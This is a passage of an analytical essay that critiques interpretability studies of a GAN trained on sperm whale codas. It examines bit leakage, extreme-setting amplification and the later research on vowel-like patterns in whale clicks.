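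Beguš and colleagues later found two patterns in real codas, one resembling vowels and the other resembling diphthongs (vowels that change as we pronounce them), and matched them to bits 0 and 3. Both patterns occur independently of coda type and of each other, which is some evidence against a correlation between acoustic regularity and the number of clicks in the training codas. However, a pattern can occur in every coda type and still be more common in some than in others. Beguš and colleagues don't report whether regularity and the number of clicks are correlated in the training codas, and the recordings aren't public.

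The six-bit network can be used to test indirectly whether a correlation in the recordings causes the leakage. If it does, bit 4, which is one of the bits that affect the number of clicks in that network, should also affect acoustic regularity. Anyone can check this with the released generator. Finding no such effect would make the correlation a much less likely explanation, but an effect could also come from how the researchers measured the two properties.

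The same detector counts the clicks and cuts each sound into the pieces used to calculate acoustic regularity. If bit 3 added noise that the detector registered as clicks, the count would rise, and the variation in frequency probably would too, since noise and clicks sound different. The published results fit this pattern, because bit 3 increases the variation and removes fewer clicks than bits 0, 2 and 4. The detector also discards peaks much lower than the highest one, so a bit that only made the clicks less even in loudness could reduce the count.

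Beguš and colleagues found that other detector settings didn't change their conclusions, which makes a large error less likely. But those tests used the same basic method, so they can't rule out a small shared error, which could account for bit 3's small effect. It would take little effort to have people count the clicks in a few hundred sounds without knowing the bit settings, and the counts could show that bit 3 has no effect to explain.

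Bit 3's effect may also be a result of unfinished training. Beguš and colleagues argue against this by comparing epochs 12,500 and 14,600, but they also write that the noisy outputs may be partly due to incomplete training. Both epochs fall in the last fifth of the run, so the comparison could easily miss a change as slow as the rotation in linear autoencoders. A better test would measure bit 3's effect at many epochs and continue training well beyond epoch 15,000.

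The published data can't be used to test for mixing, because no experiment turned on two bits together. Generating sounds from all 32 codes with the same 2,500 noise vectors would show whether bit 1 adds clicks both when bit 3 is on and when it is off. This would take 80,000 sounds, less than a third of the number in the original experiment.

The data rule out chance in the choice of noise vectors as the reason a second bit affects the same property. A second bit also does so in the six-bit network, which makes a one-off accident of training a somewhat less likely explanation.

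### Which leakage undermines a reading

An error in the measuring tool is the most serious problem, because it can make the second bit appear to affect the property when it doesn't. If the tool also misjudges the main bit, the whole reading is invalid.

Mixing is a serious problem when the second bit $b$ reverses the effect of the main bit $a$, as it does under XOR, because "$a$ raises $Y$" is then false for half of the codes. Under OR, turning on $a$ either raises $Y$ or leaves it unchanged, so the statement is never wrong about the direction of a change, but predicting its size also requires knowing $b$. Determining which case applies requires checking the full set of codes.

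If bit 1 adds clicks, it controls their number whether or not it also raises the pitch. But a correlation between the two properties undermines the claim that the network represents the number of clicks as a separate unit, and any argument based on that claim about what whales treat as separate.

Absorption makes an inactive feature weak evidence that a property is absent. For example, a word may start with S even when the "starts with S" feature is inactive, although an active feature can still be good evidence that it does. This matters most when people use a feature as an alarm, such as to detect deception, because the cases it misses may be the ones they care about.

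If a property has too many values for one bit, this only limits the reading, because the main bit still gives part of the value and the second bit gives more. If training is unfinished, the reading is limited to that point in the run, unless the main bit itself changes later. In both cases, "bit 1 adds clicks" can be true of the current network even though another bit also adds them.

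## Whether extreme settings reveal what a bit means

In the whale network, the bits' main effects stood out only at settings above 1, the highest value used in training. Beguš and colleagues argue that the generator learns a bit's effect within the training range, and that extreme values "isolate and amplify" it. But extreme settings could also produce effects that training never shaped, which would be weak evidence about the code.

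### The origin of the technique

The technique comes from a network without a code, whose 100 inputs were all noise values between −1 and 1. In *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš (2020) trained this network, WaveGAN, which he later extended into fiwGAN, on 5,463 short pieces of English speech. About 10% began with [s] and another consonant, as in *spit*, and the rest with the second consonant alone, as in *pit*. Beguš generated 3,800 sounds at ordinary settings, found an [s] in 7% of them, and used regression to identify the seven inputs most closely linked to [s].

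Setting all seven inputs together, each to the end of the training range that favoured [s], produced [s] in 73 of 100 sounds, so these inputs clearly affected [s] within that range. A single input needed much more extreme values. One of the seven, $z_{11}$, produced [s] in 87 of 100 sounds when set to −15 and in 96 when set to −25.

The best support for the amplification view comes from a test of 31 inputs, which Beguš set to 4.5 or −4.5 one at a time. Inputs with a stronger link to [s] at ordinary settings tended to produce more [s] at the extreme ones. We would have little reason to expect this if behaviour at extreme settings were unrelated to what the network had learned.

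Two inputs were clear exceptions, often producing [s] at the extreme setting but not inside the training range. Beguš warns that such an [s] may be a side effect of something else, because the network probably didn't encode it during training. His warning suggests trusting an effect at extreme settings only if a weaker version appears at ordinary ones. The whale study's claim about bit 0 doesn't clearly meet this standard, since the bit starts to raise mean frequency only at a setting of around 5.

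### Eight words at settings of 2, 5 and 15

Beguš later applied the technique to the eight-word fiwGAN. The table shows how many of 100 sounds matched the word assigned to each code when he set the "on" bits to 2, 5 or 15. He describes the outputs at 5 for only three codes.

| Code and word | Setting 2 | Setting 5 | Setting 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111, *dark* | 54 | 93 | 100 |
| 110, *ask* | 61 | 97 | 100 |
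| 100, *greasy* | 47 | | 93 |
| 101, *suit* | 46 | | 87, with an untypical vowel |
| 001, *carry* | 47 | | 100 |
| 010, *water* | 32 | | 100, with the end of the word reduced |
| 011, *year* | 50 | Both *like* and *year* | Unclear, probably a blend of the two |

At 15, the sounds for each code were almost identical, although Beguš drew new values for the 97 noise inputs each time. He concludes that extreme settings override the variation from the noise and reveal a prototype of each word.

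For five of the seven codes, the word produced at a setting of 15 was also the most common word at 2, which fits the idea that extreme settings amplify an existing tendency. But some outputs are odd prototypes. The vowel for *suit* was lower and more central than the [u] in the word. Beguš suggests that the prototype defaults to a central vowel because the vowel varies so much in the recordings, but the extreme setting may instead have distorted the vowel.

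The eighth code, 000, has no "on" bits to raise. The technique can amplify the effect of a bit being on but not off, although both values carry information.

These results describe whole codes, and they don't support reading bit 0 as the [s] bit. At a setting of 2, the code 111 produced [s]-like noise in 35 of 100 sounds. At 5, seven sounds began with it (*sark*), and at 15 Beguš transcribed all 100 as *dark*. If raising bit 0 simply amplified an [s], the [s] should have become more common. The other two bits also rose and may have suppressed it, but in that case the effect of bit 0 depends on them.

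### Why a large input makes the outputs alike

WaveGAN's architecture suggests why the noise stops mattering, but the explanation below is an inference, not a finding of these studies.

Each layer of the generator computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. Every layer except the last then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a bit $t$ and a noise value $z$ between −1 and 1 feed three such units:

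$$A=\max(0,\,t+2z),\quad B=\max(0,\,t-2z),\quad C=\max(0,\,2t+z-4)$$

| Bit t | Noise z | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 14 | 16 | 25.5 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 16 | 14 | 26.5 |

When the bit is 1, the noise determines whether A or B is active. When it is 15, the noise hardly matters, and the activities of the three units approach the ratio 1:1:2, which depends only on their weights for $t$. But C, the most active unit at 15, is never active during training, because $2t+z$ never exceeds 3 in training. Outputs at extreme settings can therefore be very consistent without reflecting anything the network learned, and an investigator could easily mistake that consistency for the bit's meaning.

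The same reasoning applies to the whole generator. Let $g$ be its output just before the final step, $c$ the code, $v$ the setting of the "on" bits, $z$ the noise and $b$ all the constants in the network. Because ReLU units and weighted sums scale with their inputs,

$$g(vc,\,z;\,b)=v\,g\!\left(c,\,\frac{z}{v};\,\frac{b}{v}\right)$$

Setting the code to [15, 15, 15] therefore has the same effect as leaving it at [1, 1, 1], dividing the noise and the constants by 15, and making the result 15 times larger. Weaker noise supports the amplification view, since it removes variation that hides the effect of the code. Weaker constants are a problem because training adjusted the constants and the weights together. In the example, the weaker constant activates C.

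A rough calculation suggests that the noise should lose its influence at about the settings Beguš used. Suppose all inputs have equally large weights in the first layer, and the weights of different inputs are unrelated. Then the 97 noise values together contribute about $\sqrt{97/3}\approx5.7$ times as much as one bit set to 1, while three bits set to $v$ contribute $\sqrt3\,v$ times as much as that one bit.

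| Setting of all three bits | Contribution of the code relative to the noise | Sounds transcribed as *dark* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 54 of 100 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 93 of 100 |
| 15 | 4.6 | 100 of 100 |

The code overtakes the noise between 2 and 5. The true crossover may be lower, because Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš found larger average weights for code entries than for noise inputs in a related network.

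WaveGAN's final step limits the output to between −1 and 1, so very large settings should push sounds to that limit. This fits the 2020 experiment, in which the [s] reached the maximum amplitude in all 100 sounds at a setting of −25, and its loudness changed little beyond about 3.5.

Investigators could also use the formula to design a test without extreme settings, leaving the code at [1, 1, 1] and dividing only the noise by 15. If the network still produced *dark* every time, the code alone would account for the consistency. If it didn't, the result at 15 would depend on the weaker constants. Each input would stay within its training range, although training would almost never draw so many small noise values at once.

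### Where the technique fails

The technique doesn't work on every network. The 13-bit network that Beguš trained on the whole of TIMIT had learned to associate codes with words, but its outputs became unintelligible when the bits were set far outside the training range.

In the whale network, settings below −1 produced noise too often for Beguš and colleagues to measure anything, whichever bit they changed. By the ReLU argument, this may be because a negative setting reverses a bit's contribution to every first-layer unit, which never happened in training. In the 2020 network, $z_{11}$ took both positive and negative values during training, so setting it to −15 went further in a direction the network had already been trained on.

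The whale properties also separated at different settings, from just above 1 for the number of clicks to around 5 for mean frequency. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge that separation need not start at the same setting for every property. This makes their readings hard to refute, because when a property fails to separate, they can say the range of settings was too short, as they do for acoustic regularity.

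If one large input swamps the rest, the output for any bit approaches a fixed pattern, and most measurements of it should level off whether or not the bit has a clear meaning. Beguš and colleagues take the leveling of the other bits' curves as evidence that those bits are losing their secondary effects, but the curves could level off for this reason alone. The height at which a curve levels off could still provide information about the bit's weights.

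The limit on the output could even add clicks to the count. The detector ignores peaks below 0.4 of the highest one. Suppose two peaks have heights of 2 and 0.4 before the final tanh step. They come out at 0.96 and 0.38, a ratio of 0.39, so the detector counts one click. If both peaks double, they come out at nearly 1 and 0.66, and the detector counts two, although the sound only got louder. This can't fully explain the effect of bit 1, because raising the other bits doesn't add clicks above 1. But it could contribute, and anyone can check the released generators for sounds that reach the limit.

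Beguš and colleagues reached the same conclusions about the number of clicks when they used an earlier training epoch or other detector settings. These checks don't test the use of extreme values, because the earlier network would respond to a large input in the same general way.

Extreme settings seem useful for finding effects a bit might have. The evidence that it has them must come from the values 0 and 1, because those are the values the generator was trained on.

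### Vowel-like patterns in real codas

Even if bit 0 does control mean frequency in generated codas, that is a fact only about the network. Separate evidence is needed to show that the frequency content of real codas varies in a structured way, and further evidence to show that whales use this variation to communicate. Beguš and colleagues claim causation only inside the model, but they also suggest that whales may actively control the acoustic properties of their calls and encode meaning in them.

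The network did lead them to look at real calls. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) examined the frequency content of individual clicks, which biologists had largely ignored in favour of click numbers and timing. They found two kinds of coda, which they call a-codas and i-codas. The frequency spectrum of the clicks has a single peak in an a-coda and two clearly separate peaks in an i-coda. Human vowels also differ in their frequency peaks, which phoneticians call formants. Within some codas, the peaks rise or fall from click to click, which the researchers compare to diphthongs.

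*How articulate are the whales*, an analysis on a web forum, treats the vowel labels as a naming convention with no other connection to human vowels. Beguš and his co-workers tested for a closer connection in a second study, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*. According to Shavit-Weiner, in *Sperm whale clicks contain vowel-like patterns similar to human speech*, they started with 3,948 codas from 15 females and young whales off Dominica and analysed the 1,144 clearest. Kemeny (2026), in *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, describes four main results:

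- About half of the 1+1+3 codas were a-codas and half were i-codas, while a-codas were more common in other coda types.
- The a-codas lasted significantly longer than the i-codas.
- The i-codas came in short and long versions.
- When a whale switched between the two kinds, the first click of the new coda sometimes matched the kind before it. The researchers compare this to coarticulation, the influence of neighbouring speech sounds on one another.

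The difference between coda types complicates the network study's argument that the two frequency patterns are independent of coda type. If i-codas are more common among 1+1+3 codas, a coda's timing helps predict its frequency content. This might explain why bit 0 affects both mean frequency and timing regularity in the network. 1+1+3 is the only irregular type in the training data, so if i-codas have a higher mean frequency, one bit could plausibly raise the frequency and make the timing less regular.

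The published experiment measured mean frequency, which can rise without any change in the number of peaks. Later studies could test the reading of bit 0 more directly by simply counting the peaks in codas generated with the bit at 0 and at 1. A switch between one peak and two would support the reading.

### Objections to the coda vowels

Several marine biologists rejected the 2025 study's interpretation and think the patterns are more likely to be recording artefacts or by-products of alertness than language-like signals (Science News, *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*).

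Beguš and colleagues argued in that study that the patterns are not an artefact of whale movement, because they are highly structured, fall into distinct categories and occur in exchanges between whales. After the 2026 study, the researchers added that whales produce clicks and vowel-like qualities by different physical mechanisms, so random by-products of clicking wouldn't follow the patterns they found. According to Kemeny, Beguš thinks the whales probably control the differences.

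The 2026 results make a simple recording artefact less likely, since the artefact would have to vary with coda type and duration. They are weaker evidence against alertness as the explanation. An alert whale might choose different coda types, click faster and change the shape of its air passages, which would link all three without any deliberate control of the vowel. If the whale's alertness changed gradually, the first click of a new coda could also resemble the previous coda.

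The network can't show whether the patterns are artefacts, because it is trained to produce sounds that resemble the recordings. If the recorder added a second frequency peak to some clicks, a good generator would learn to add it too. The vowel studies aren't a fully independent check, because their recordings come from the same project, waters and years as the network's training data.

It is unknown whether whales use the difference to communicate. The 2026 study, as quoted by SoylentNews, acknowledges that "the meanings conveyed by sperm whale codas have not been established". The patterns occur in exchanges, but this doesn't show that listeners respond to them. *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates* (Cordivari, 2026), which tested claims from an earlier study of coda rhythm and timing, found that even the structure of these exchanges is in dispute.

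Cordivari counted how often one whale began a coda within two seconds after another whale finished. This happened in 13.6% of neighbouring pairs of codas, compared with 23.4% when Cordivari shuffled the intervals between each whale's own codas. Overlapping codas were more common than expected, at 25.4% compared with about 16%. The whales therefore took turns less often than expected by chance, although both results assume the whales were within about 750 metres of one another on average. Cordivari didn't test the coda vowels, but a claim that whales exchange or match vowels would need a similar comparison with chance.

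The most direct evidence would come from playing whales pairs of codas that differ only in vowel quality and measuring whether the whales respond differently. Different responses would show that listeners can use the information, but not that callers control it, because whales could also learn to recognise an involuntary sign of alertness. To test for control, researchers would need to check whether callers change vowels depending on their audience or the preceding coda while their alertness stays the same.
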